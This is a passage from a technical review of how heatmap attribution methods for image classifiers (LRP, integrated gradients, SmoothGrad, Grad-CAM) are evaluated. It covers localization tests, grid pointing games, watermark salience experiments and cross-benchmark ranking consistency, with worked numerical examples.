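The gradient-based methods were therefore tuned less thoroughly. The three SmoothGrad settings differ only in the amount of noise, and the four integrated gradients settings differ only in the number of steps. All four use a black image as the baseline, even though Hesse and colleagues had found that the choice of baseline matters. The grid also leaves out squared SmoothGrad, which is a natural candidate because squaring tends to concentrate a heatmap.

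On ResNet-50, this imbalance doesn't explain the gamma composite's lead over the gradient settings in the benchmark. With the settings chosen for deletion instead of localization, the composite's AL is still 0.700, compared with 0.544 for SmoothGrad and 0.507 for integrated gradients. An untested gradient variant might come closer.

On VGG-16, tuning matters more. Choosing the gamma rule's settings for deletion improves its deletion score from 10.07 to 7.89, which moves it from behind SmoothGrad to well ahead. These settings also do better than those chosen for localization on both main localization measures, scoring 0.615 against 0.601 in AL and 0.793 against 0.692 in the pointing game. This suggests that 50 photographs are too few to choose settings reliably.

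In the Routing Game, a temperature setting, τ, directly affects AL. The method raises each input's contribution to a neuron to the power 1/τ before computing that input's share of the neuron's relevance. In the two-pixel network, the contributions to the output neuron are 1 and 8, so h₂ gets 8/9 of the relevance, or 89%, when τ = 1. When τ = 0.5, the contributions become 1 and 64, and h₂ gets 98%. On ViT-B/16, lowering τ from 1 to 0.3 with the other settings fixed raised AL from 0.461 to 0.723. The best deletion score came at τ = 0.7, where AL was only 0.556. Lowering τ further sharpened the heatmap and improved its agreement with the mask, but made it a worse guide to what the network needed.

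Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, tuned LRP automatically with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm tries values for the LRP rule's constants in each layer of VGG-16, keeps the ones that score best on 64 ImageNet photographs, and tries new values near them. It can optimize faithfulness, stability under small changes to the image, or sparseness, which measures how concentrated a heatmap is. Localization was not one of the goals. The tuned alpha-beta rule reached a sparseness of 0.67, compared with 0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for basic LRP.

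The comparison shows that LRP can be tuned to a metric, but not that it is better than gradient-based methods, because those were run at fixed settings. The faithfulness results are also hard to interpret because the paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for the tuned alpha-beta rule and 2.24 for a competing method.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) instead proposes a rule that has no settings to tune and avoids dividing by values close to zero. Nobody can adjust such a rule afterwards to suit a benchmark, although its designers can still choose the rule itself for its results. Part of the evidence for this rule is that its highest scores seem more focused on the object, especially near its edges.

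### When a classifier relies on the background

The main objection to all these tests is that a classifier may use the background. If a network recognises boats by the water, a faithful heatmap highlights the water and fails the test. LRP's own developers have treated relevance outside the object as a discovery about the classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* measures it with the outside-inside relevance ratio:

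μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside the box)

Suppose a box contains 100 pixels with a total relevance of 60, and the 300 pixels outside it have a total of 40. AL is then 0.6, and μ is (40/300)/(60/100) = 0.22. The paper interprets a high μ as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context, but a localization test counts the same pattern as a fault in the heatmap. The value of μ alone can't show which interpretation is right.

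Zhang and colleagues give examples of both readings. For a network they had trained to tag photographs, the heatmap for "father" highlighted mostly the child. They concluded that the network may rely on a child being present to recognise a father. When another heatmap, for "sink", pointed to the tap, they called it a failure, although they attributed it to taps and sinks often appearing together. If the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the heatmap was correct and should not have counted as a miss in the pointing game.

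Defenders of localization tests can reply that every method explains the same network on the same photographs, so the network's use of context is the same for all of them and differences in average score must come from the methods. *Playing the Network Backward* adds that masks provide an external standard, while deletion tests rely on unnatural images.

The reply justifies treating a very low score as a warning, particularly if other methods find the object on the same images, but not treating the highest-scoring heatmap as the best. If 70% of the evidence that a classifier uses lies on the object, a heatmap with an AL of 0.7 is correct, and one with 0.9 scores higher but exaggerates the object's importance. On ViT-B/16, the Routing Game has a higher AL than AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers (0.711 against 0.644), but a worse deletion score (7.48 against 6.43). The paper acknowledges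 that sharper heatmaps can leave out evidence that the network used outside the mask.

Localization results are therefore more convincing when a deletion test supports them, as it does for the gamma composite on ResNet-50. A more direct solution is to build images in which only one part can contain evidence for the class, for instance by placing photographs of different classes in a grid.

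## Images built so that the relevant region is known

An experimenter who builds the test images can control where the evidence for a class lies. Researchers have tiled photographs into grids, rendered artificial scenes and stamped watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. But these images are less realistic. Grids differ from the single photographs a classifier was trained on, and a classifier trained on rendered birds may work differently from one trained on real birds. The experimenter also controls only what evidence is available, and a network may use just part of it.

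### Photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game, which dates from 2021, tests whether a heatmap finds the right photograph among several. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tiled four ImageNet photographs from different classes into one image. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is

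L = (positive relevance in that class's tile) / (positive relevance in the whole grid)

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its relevance evenly scores 0.25.

The 2022 experiments left out LRP. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, added it and used deeper networks (VGG-19 and ResNet-152), with 2,000 heatmaps per method. Its main LRP composite uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the box rule in the first convolutional layer and the z-plus rule in the others.

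At the pixel level, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients all did badly. Their positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. The LRP composite did well.

Rao and colleagues also computed heatmaps for a middle layer and for the last convolutional layer. LRP did well at every depth. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, which people normally apply there. Explaining only the end of a network is much easier than explaining all of it, so comparing Grad-CAM at the last layer with gradient methods at the pixels favors Grad-CAM.

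Much of the gap at the pixel level arises because L counts only positive scores. Suppose gradient times input gives the correct tile positive scores totaling 60 and negative scores totaling −40, and gives each of the other three tiles totals of 50 and −55. The net score is 20 for the correct tile and −5 for each of the others, so summing the scores by tile identifies the correct one. But L is 60/(60 + 150) = 0.29. If a blur averaged the scores within each tile, only the correct tile would stay positive and L would be 1.

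The experiments fit this account. On VGG-19, blurring the integrated gradients heatmap with a filter 257 pixels wide raised its score above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring gradient times input also helped on VGG-19, but not on ResNet-18 or a VGG-19 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalization moves the evidence for and against a class into the biases, which gradient times input leaves out.

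LRP's high score also depends on signs, so γ must not be too small. According to the extended paper, a rule favouring positive contributions preserves the signs that relevance had near the output, so the pixel heatmap keeps the last layer's good localization. The paper acknowledges that such a heatmap leaves out negative contributions in the layers between the pixels and the last layer. LRP does lead on grids, but a simple blur removes much of that lead, at least over integrated gradients.

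A grid also tests only whether relevance falls in the right quarter of the image. A heatmap whose fine detail hardly depends on the class, like those Sixt and colleagues got from a composite on VGG-16, could still score well. The test is still used, for instance in *How to Probe* (2025), which applies it to LRP, integrated gradients and other methods.

### Cutting the connections between tiles

A faithful heatmap can still get a low grid score. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the classifier's score for the other breed, and a faithful heatmap then marks both dogs.

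Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by altering the network. In their DiFull design, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification layers, so a class score cannot depend on the other tiles. Any relevance outside the correct tile is therefore wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that mark a class's features wherever they appear. A less strict design, DiPart, lets the convolutional filters extend slightly across the tile borders, and its results were similar.

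The gradient-based methods that had failed on the ordinary grid were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. LRP was nearly perfect as well. Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. It averages the gradients over all positions, which removes the information about which copy affected the score.

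DiFull catches only gross errors, because a heatmap that covers the whole correct tile evenly also scores 1. Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass.

Whether LRP passes depends on how the network is wired. The extended paper adds a layer that leaves every output unchanged but sends z-plus relevance to the wrong tiles. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution of 2 from its own tile. The new layer gives it two more inputs, which carry 10 and −10 from a disconnected tile and always cancel. The neuron's value is still 2, and the gradient is the same. Under the basic LRP rule, the relevance of the two new inputs cancels too. But the z-plus rule counts only the positive contributions, 2 and 10, so the disconnected tile receives 10/12 of the relevance, or 83%.

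Nobody would build such a layer for practical use, but it shows that the z-plus rule can give most of the relevance to pixels with no influence on the output. No purely gradient-based method can do this. Trained networks may contain weaker forms of the same cancellation, which a grid score would not reveal.

### Certified heatmaps

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, combined the grid with a guarantee of stability. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

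1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15 to the image 100 times, and compute a heatmap for each copy.
2. In each heatmap, mark the K% of pixels with the highest scores.
3. Certify a pixel as important if the sample shows, with high confidence, that its chance of being marked exceeds τ = 0.75. Certify it as unimportant if its chance of being unmarked exceeds τ. Leave the rest undecided.

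A theorem then guarantees that no change to the image smaller than R can alter a certified label, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 · 0.674 ≈ 0.10

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The guarantee covers the labels obtained from the noisy copies, not the original heatmap.

The certified grid score is the share of certified important pixels that lie in the correct tile. Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five networks, but ran LRP only on the four convolutional ones. They concluded that LRP and RISE offered the best balance of grid score, stability and performance in a deletion test. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the class score high.

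LRP did not always have the highest grid score. On ResNet-18 with R = 0.10, the plain gradient scored highest at the pixels, followed by gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. But the gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. A method that certifies only ten pixels scores 0.9 if nine of them are in the correct tile, but ten pixels give the user very little information.

The score also penalizes stable methods when K is large. With K = 50%, a method that certified the entire top-ranked half of its heatmap could score at most 0.5, because the correct tile is only a quarter of the grid. With K = 10%, this limit disappears, and LRP, RISE and occlusion had nearly perfect scores.

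In the deletion test, removing the pixels selected by LRP and RISE caused the steepest early fall in the network's confidence. That result is harder to interpret because the test removes only certified pixels, so it alters the image less for methods that have few of them. The safest conclusion is that this LRP composite keeps roughly the same top pixels under slight noise, while gradient-based heatmaps do not. This stability is useful, but it does not guarantee that the heatmap is correct.

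### Rendered shapes and birds

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests ten methods, including LRP, on computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the benchmark measures how much of the heatmap's relevance falls on that sphere. The benchmark has 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each, and about 140,000 questions.

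Changing the question changes which object is relevant without changing the image. According to the paper, an ordinary image classifier detects the features of every class until its last layers, so similar heatmaps for two classes may accurately reflect how it works. This only partly defends the LRP rules that failed the class comparisons by Sixt and colleagues, because basic LRP passed them.

The outlines show which object a question is about, which may differ from the pixels the network used. For complicated questions, the researchers drew several alternative masks because no single definition of the relevant objects was obviously right. They also chose each method's best settings on the benchmark itself. SmoothGrad, for example, had four formulas, five noise levels and four sample sizes, or 80 combinations, not counting the ten ways to merge the colour channels. This tuning favours methods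 with many settings, and the scores are a poor guide to how a method performs for someone who has no masks to tune it on.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on, whereas a bird with a grey patch over its beak might not. The same group later adapted the idea to photographs in its single-deletion score.

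One test removes each part in turn and checks whether the fall in the class score matches the part's total relevance. Another makes heatmaps of the same picture for two other species and checks whether each heatmap favours the parts that species shares with the pictured bird. Integrated gradients had the best average result among the methods that work on all three networks. The only version of LRP tested was for vision transformers. It had the second-highest overall score, behind a network designed to be easy to explain. FunnyBirds therefore does not compare LRP with gradients on convolutional networks. Every method was better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

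### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to both families of methods in *Feature salience*. LRP's developers had presented heatmaps that highlighted a copyright tag on horse photographs as evidence that a classifier relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues asked whether a heatmap would highlight such a mark because it stands out, even if the classifier did not rely on it.

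They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs, 128 pixels square, and made a pale, translucent watermark from a logo and some text. They then trained small convolutional networks under three conditions:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of the pictures in each class had it.
- **No watermark:** none of the training pictures had it.

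Each condition had 25 networks, from five splits of the data and five random starting points. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The confounded networks reached 92.3% on similar test pictures but only 79.0% when the watermark was equally common in both classes, so they had clearly learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 89% on every test set.

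The researchers then computed heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, deconvolution, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients), LRP's epsilon rule, and its alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. As a control they added a Laplace filter, which detects edges and has no access to the network. They measured the relative importance of the watermark:

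RIW = (average absolute score on the watermark's pixels) / (average absolute score over the whole image)

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are no more important than average. The table gives the mean for cat pictures.

| Training condition and test picture | Integrated gradients | LRP, epsilon | LRP, alpha-beta | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, watermark shown | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
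| Balanced, watermark shown | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| No watermark in training, watermark shown | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.18 | 1.79 |
| Confounded, watermark absent | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

All the methods highlighted the watermark whether or not it predicted the class, and the networks trained without watermarks produced the highest values. Across the three conditions, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly follow visual salience (brightness and sharp edges) rather than what the network has learned.

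The 2 or 3% understates the effect of training because it comes from a pool that includes the pictures without a watermark, where training made almost no difference. For watermarked cat pictures only, a rough calculation from the published means and standard errors gives about 19% for the alpha-beta rule, 16% for the epsilon rule and 11% for integrated gradients. Training therefore affected the heatmaps, slightly more with the two LRP rules than with integrated gradients, but the effect would still be hard to see in a single heatmap, which is what an engineer usually looks at.

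RIW also ignores the signs of the pixel scores. Suppose two watermark pixels contribute 5 and 5 to the dog score in a confounded network, and 5 and −5 in a balanced network that has learned to cancel out the watermark. Only the first network uses the watermark as evidence, but the absolute scores add up to 10 in both. Signed totals might have separated the two conditions better.

A more basic problem is that Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps highlight features that carry information about the class, whereas faithfulness depends on which features the network responds to, informative or not. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8% on clean pictures, but 84.7% when most of the dogs and few of the cats had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark disturbed their output, so a heatmap that highlights it may be faithful. The balanced condition is more troubling, because the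 watermark barely affected those networks' accuracy.

Despite this, a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the tag. Testing for a suspected shortcut requires removing the tag, or pasting it onto other pictures, and seeing whether the class score changes.

### Brightness and the encoding of colour

Clark and colleagues next reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy hardly changed. But with the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. The alpha-beta rule and deconvolution still gave the watermark more importance.

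This reversal is expected of methods that multiply by the input, as integrated gradients and the epsilon rule with a small ε in effect do. A pale watermark has large pixel values in the usual encoding and so gets large scores, but in the reversed encoding both its values and its scores are near zero. Sensitivity analysis, which the study did not include, does not multiply by the input. If two networks respond identically to the picture under the two encodings, their gradients differ only in sign, which sensitivity analysis discards. This favours the plain gradient, though it would not stop the gradient from reacting to edges.

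A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 COCO photographs of animals or vehicles with colours encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded condition, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline condition, they did neither. The confounded networks relied heavily on lightness, and their accuracy fell from 96.8% to 64.3% on balanced test pictures.

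Every method except deconvolution assigned the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Multiplication by the input probably explains much of this too, since brighter pictures have larger values in that channel. The difference in importance between bright and dark pictures was larger for the confounded networks, especially with the alpha-beta rule, so training again had some effect.

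Both experiments used one kind of small network and default settings. They did not include the composites with gamma or z-plus rules that did well on grids.

### From built images to ordinary photographs

Salience alone cannot explain the LRP composite's score on the grids. All four tiles are photographs with edges and bright areas of their own, so an edge filter should score about 0.25, and the composite scored far higher. Its heatmaps must therefore carry information about which tile supports the class, although salience could still determine which pixels they highlight within that tile.

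Rendered scenes offer less protection against heatmaps that score well without reflecting what the network uses. Every object stands out on a plain grey surface, so an edge filter would place most of its relevance on objects without using any network. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks with conspicuous inserted features, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, can make heatmaps look better than they are. The CLEVR questions reduce the problem by asking about one object among several, but a large shiny sphere may still receive more relevance than a small dull one.

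Some evidence suggests that findings from built images carry over to more realistic ones. When Hesse and colleagues gave their birds textured parts and photographic backgrounds, the measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. For the grids, the closest check on ordinary photographs is the pooled pointing game in *Playing the Network Backward*, where LRP with the gamma rule was among the leaders on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but not on VGG-16. Pooling also brought the leading methods' scores closer together, much as blurring did on the grids. The results on ordinary photographs support the grid finding that a suitable LRP composite points to the right region, and they give the same reason to compare it with smoothed gradients before attributing the difference to LRP.

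## Whether rankings hold across networks, datasets and metrics

Most of the comparisons so far ranked heatmap methods on a few networks and one or two image datasets. An engineer using a different network needs to know whether the rankings still hold. In 2024 several groups tested this by comparing many methods across many combinations of network, dataset and metric.

### How to compare two rankings

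Suppose one test ranks SmoothGrad first, the plain gradient second and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) third. Another test also puts SmoothGrad first but swaps the other two. Kendall's tau compares the methods two at a time. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed:

τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / (all pairs) = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33

Spearman's correlation uses the number of places d that each method moves, which here is 0, 1 and 1. For n methods,

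ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5

Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones. As the example shows, they can give different values for the same two rankings, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation from another.

### Meta-Rank

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, built a benchmark called Meta-Rank that covers eight methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, deconvolution, DeepLIFT and LRP. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets (ImageNet, scenes from Places, photographs of dishes, and remote-sensing images from NWPU-RESISC45) in 13 combinations. They ran the deletion test twice on each combination, once deleting the most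 relevant pixels first and once the least relevant first, which gave 26 test cases.

In each case, they ranked the methods by how the network's accuracy changed as pixels disappeared. They called a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong. For three of the networks and three of the datasets, they compared rankings that differed in only one respect:

| What differs | Comparisons with strong agreement |
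|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

On ImageNet, with the most relevant pixels removed first, LRP came last on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

The threshold of 0.8 is strict for a list of eight methods. If the first method drops to fifth place and the rest keep their order, the squared rank differences sum to 16 + 4 = 20 and the correlation falls to 0.76. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would exceed 0.8 less than 2% of the time, so the rankings are related, but they still differ too much for anyone to pick a method from a single test case.

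Rankings were much more stable within one training run than across architectures. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the remote-sensing images. The rankings at 100 and 150 differed from the final one by a single change, and the ranking at 50 by slightly more. This consistency between similar networks suggests that the disagreement between architectures isn't just random measurement error, though it could still come from a bias in the test that affects each architecture differently.

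Meta-Rank also tested ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with averages of their neighbours, and concluded that it was no more consistent than ordinary removal. This evidence is thin because it comes from only four test cases. They give six pairs, four of which differ in both network and dataset. The original ROAD paper had found only moderate agreement, by Meta-Rank's standard, between the two removal orders.

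### LRP's place in Meta-Rank

Meta-Rank merges the 26 rankings into one score per method. For each pair of methods, it takes the share P of rankings in which the first beats the second and converts it to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). It then fits scores whose differences match these log-odds. A method that beats another in 20 of 26 rankings should score log(20/6) = 1.2 higher.

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
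|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Sensitivity analysis | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap between sensitivity analysis and LRP corresponds to winning about 14 of 26 cases, which is nearly a tie, while the gap between gradient times input and LRP corresponds to winning about 24 of 26. The main text does not name the LRP rule. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a small ε should have scored about the same as gradient times input, so the large gap suggests a different rule, or software that handles biases or normalization differently.

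Gradient times input's first place in Meta-Rank is surprising, because the method scored far below sensitivity analysis when Blücher and colleagues tested both on ResNet-50. Their test averaged the scores within superpixels, so positive and negative scores could cancel. Meta-Rank ranks single pixels, so scores can't cancel this way.

Meta-Rank also measures accuracy, whereas the 2015 comparison measured the class score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* objects to accuracy because a heatmap explains the score of one class, while accuracy depends on the scores of all classes. Suppose one pixel adds 5 to the score for "cat" and 5 to the score for "dog", a second adds 3 to "cat" only, and a third adds 1 to "dog" only. The network answers "cat", by 8 to 6. Removing the first pixel leaves 3 to 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing the second leaves 5 to 6,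 so the answer changes. A correct heatmap for "cat" ranks the first pixel above the second, so it would do worse when measured by accuracy than a heatmap that ranks the second pixel first.

### LATEC

In the LATEC benchmark, Klein and colleagues combined their 17 methods and 20 metrics with several networks and datasets. For images, they used ImageNet, retinal scans and remote-sensing images, with two convolutional networks and a transformer. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, three measure complexity, and six measure robustness, which is how little a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

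The table shows how some of the 14 methods ranked on the convolutional networks, with tied methods sharing a rank. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
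| Plain gradient | 11.5 | 6 | 10 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

LRP tied with the plain gradient near the bottom for faithfulness but beat it on the other two criteria. Klein and colleagues suggest that LRP assigns relevance to very few pixels and misses others that matter. They used the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the fully connected ones, and chose each method's settings by eye on five images per dataset. LRP's low faithfulness ranking may partly reflect these settings, since the more thoroughly tuned gamma composite in *Playing the Network Backward* did well in deletion on ResNet-50.

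LATEC and Meta-Rank seem to contradict each other about what makes rankings change. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks, while the metrics often disagreed. They tested whether each method's rank varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would. For gradient times input, DeepLIFT, occlusion and one other method, it did so in only about 27% of cases.

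Averaging explains at least part of the contradiction. Meta-Rank compares rankings from single tests, whereas LATEC compares ranks averaged over many metrics. If a method's rank varies independently by about four positions between metrics, its average over 11 metrics varies by only about 4/√11 = 1.2 positions. Average ranks also cluster near the middle of the list, so methods can swap order even when their averages barely change.

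The benchmarks still disagree after averaging. Ranking the six methods they share by faithfulness, using LATEC's ranks for convolutional networks, gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.35 between the two benchmarks. But both place LRP next to the plain gradient, which is hard to reconcile with LRP's clear lead in 2015.

### Testing metrics with random heatmaps and edge maps

A metric should at least give a worthless heatmap a low score. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* by comparing 14 heatmap methods and two controls: a map of random values, which they call "uniform", and the output of an edge detector. Neither control uses the network, so they expected a good metric to rank the random map last and the edge map second to last. They checked this for five convolutional networks on each of three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs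 and chest X-rays).

The deletion test here uses zero as the infill. Insertion starts from a black or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

| Metric | Edge map second to last | Random map last | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion, black image | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion, blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
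| Adversarial perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

Deletion did worst, with the random map even scoring slightly better than Grad-CAM on average over all 15 combinations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* had found the same problem on ImageNet and traced it to the scattered holes that a random map makes. In that study, removing random pixels only from within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest made the score fall faster than following either Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one.

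The last row of the table is Nieradzik and colleagues' own metric, which avoids holes altogether:

1. Change every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, up or down, in whichever direction the gradient indicates will hurt the classification most.
2. Undo the changes, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest.
3. Record how quickly the class probability recovers.

SmoothGrad came first on all three datasets and the plain gradient second. The study did not include LRP.

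This metric favours gradients by construction, because the changes are tiny and follow the gradient. In the two-pixel network at (1, 4), lowering both pixels by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.045. Restoring x₁ recovers 0.03 of that, and restoring x₂ recovers 0.015. Sensitivity analysis ranks x₁ first and gets the best possible result, while every version of LRP ranks x₂ first. With insertion into a blurred image, however, the plain gradient had the worst average of the 14 methods.

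The new metric's lead in consistency is also partly an artefact of the controls, which it always ranks last and in the same order. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and the 29 that include a control therefore agree automatically. Without those pairs, the average tau falls from 0.466 to about 0.30 for the 14 real methods, which means that two rankings put about 65% of the remaining pairs in the same order on average.

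Passing the control test is useful evidence, but only about the bottom of the ranking. Consistency also doesn't show that a ranking is right. In 2015, comparing methods by the file size of their heatmaps put LRP first on every dataset, although that measure doesn't involve the classifier.

### Changing the winner through the settings

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far a researcher could steer a comparison using only settings common in the literature. They compared LRP, sensitivity analysis and KernelSHAP in a deletion test, varying the number of pixels removed per step (three options), the infill (three options) and whether to normalize the heatmap, which gives 18 versions of the test.

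Changing only the infill was enough to change the winner on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

On small chest X-rays, each of the three methods could be made to win by changing the settings. On 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, sensitivity analysis had the best score every time, even when the search was for settings that would favour another method. With the usual settings it scored 124.93, against 129.61 for LRP (lower is better).

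To address this, they rank the methods under every version of the test and average the ranks, with lower being better. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and sensitivity analysis 0.41. The order was the same on ImageNet alone, at 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. Sensitivity analysis won the published ImageNet comparisons, so it must have done badly under most of the other settings. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about LRP depending on whether they reported one of those comparisons or the average, even if they reported it accurately.

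Averaging across versions of the test makes it harder to pick a convenient one, but someone still has to decide which versions to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. In a related proposal, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) suggests that benchmarks scoring networks on explanation stability should publish how much each network's score varies with the attribution method.

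### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed that the choice of test matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from examples and theory, that rankings from deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to the infill. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods including LRP on three remote-sensing datasets. Occlusion did best on one faithfulness metric, averaging 0.73, while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for first on another. On a third metric, a random baseline had the highest score on every dataset, averaging 0.97. Some results carried over between datasets. For example, Grad-CAM had the best localization scores with one exception.

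*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) repeated part of the single-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues on ResNet-50. Its scores for two versions of integrated gradients were within 0.003 of the originals, but which version did better depended on the dataset.

### Unreliable metrics or different questions

One interpretation of this disagreement is that the metrics are unreliable. The best evidence comes from tests that differ only in the infill. The choice between noise and blur shouldn't decide which heatmap better shows the parts of a photograph the classifier used. A random map that beats Grad-CAM is also hard to explain any other way.

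The other interpretation is that the metrics measure different properties and so should rank methods differently. Nauta and Trienes (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and sorted their evaluations under twelve properties of an explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* argues that a metric is a fair test of a method only if both have the same goal. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies begins with specifying the question. They also warn that scores for single pixels are not directly comparable with scores for groups of pixels unless the grouping is stated.

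The two-pixel network supports this second view, since setting pixels to zero favours LRP's ranking and changing them slightly favours the gradient's. This kind of disagreement is no reason to distrust either metric. Klein and colleagues give a less reassuring example, in which occlusion ranks high on a metric that replaces whole regions and lower on metrics that change a few pixels at a time. The first metric works almost exactly as occlusion does, so occlusion's high score shows little more than the similarity between the two.

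Neither interpretation fully explains why rankings differ between networks. A method may really explain one architecture better than another, as Samek and colleagues suggested for LRP on VGG-16. A reliable metric should then produce different rankings for different networks, and a single leaderboard for all of them would be misleading however many tests went into it. It would be safer to compare methods on the network that needs explaining, and the results from saved checkpoints suggest that the comparison need not be repeated after every round of training.

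## Comparisons on vision transformers

Vision transformers contain operations that the original LRP rules cannot handle, so researchers had to devise new rules before comparing LRP with gradient-based methods on these networks. Some of the new rules are nearly the same as corrections that other researchers made to the gradient.

### Patches, attention and layer normalization

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common model, divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch, and computes the class scores from that token at the end.

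Attention layers pass information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the query of token j with the key of token i to get a number Zⱼᵢ, which is high if they match well. Softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token j is the weighted sum of the values:

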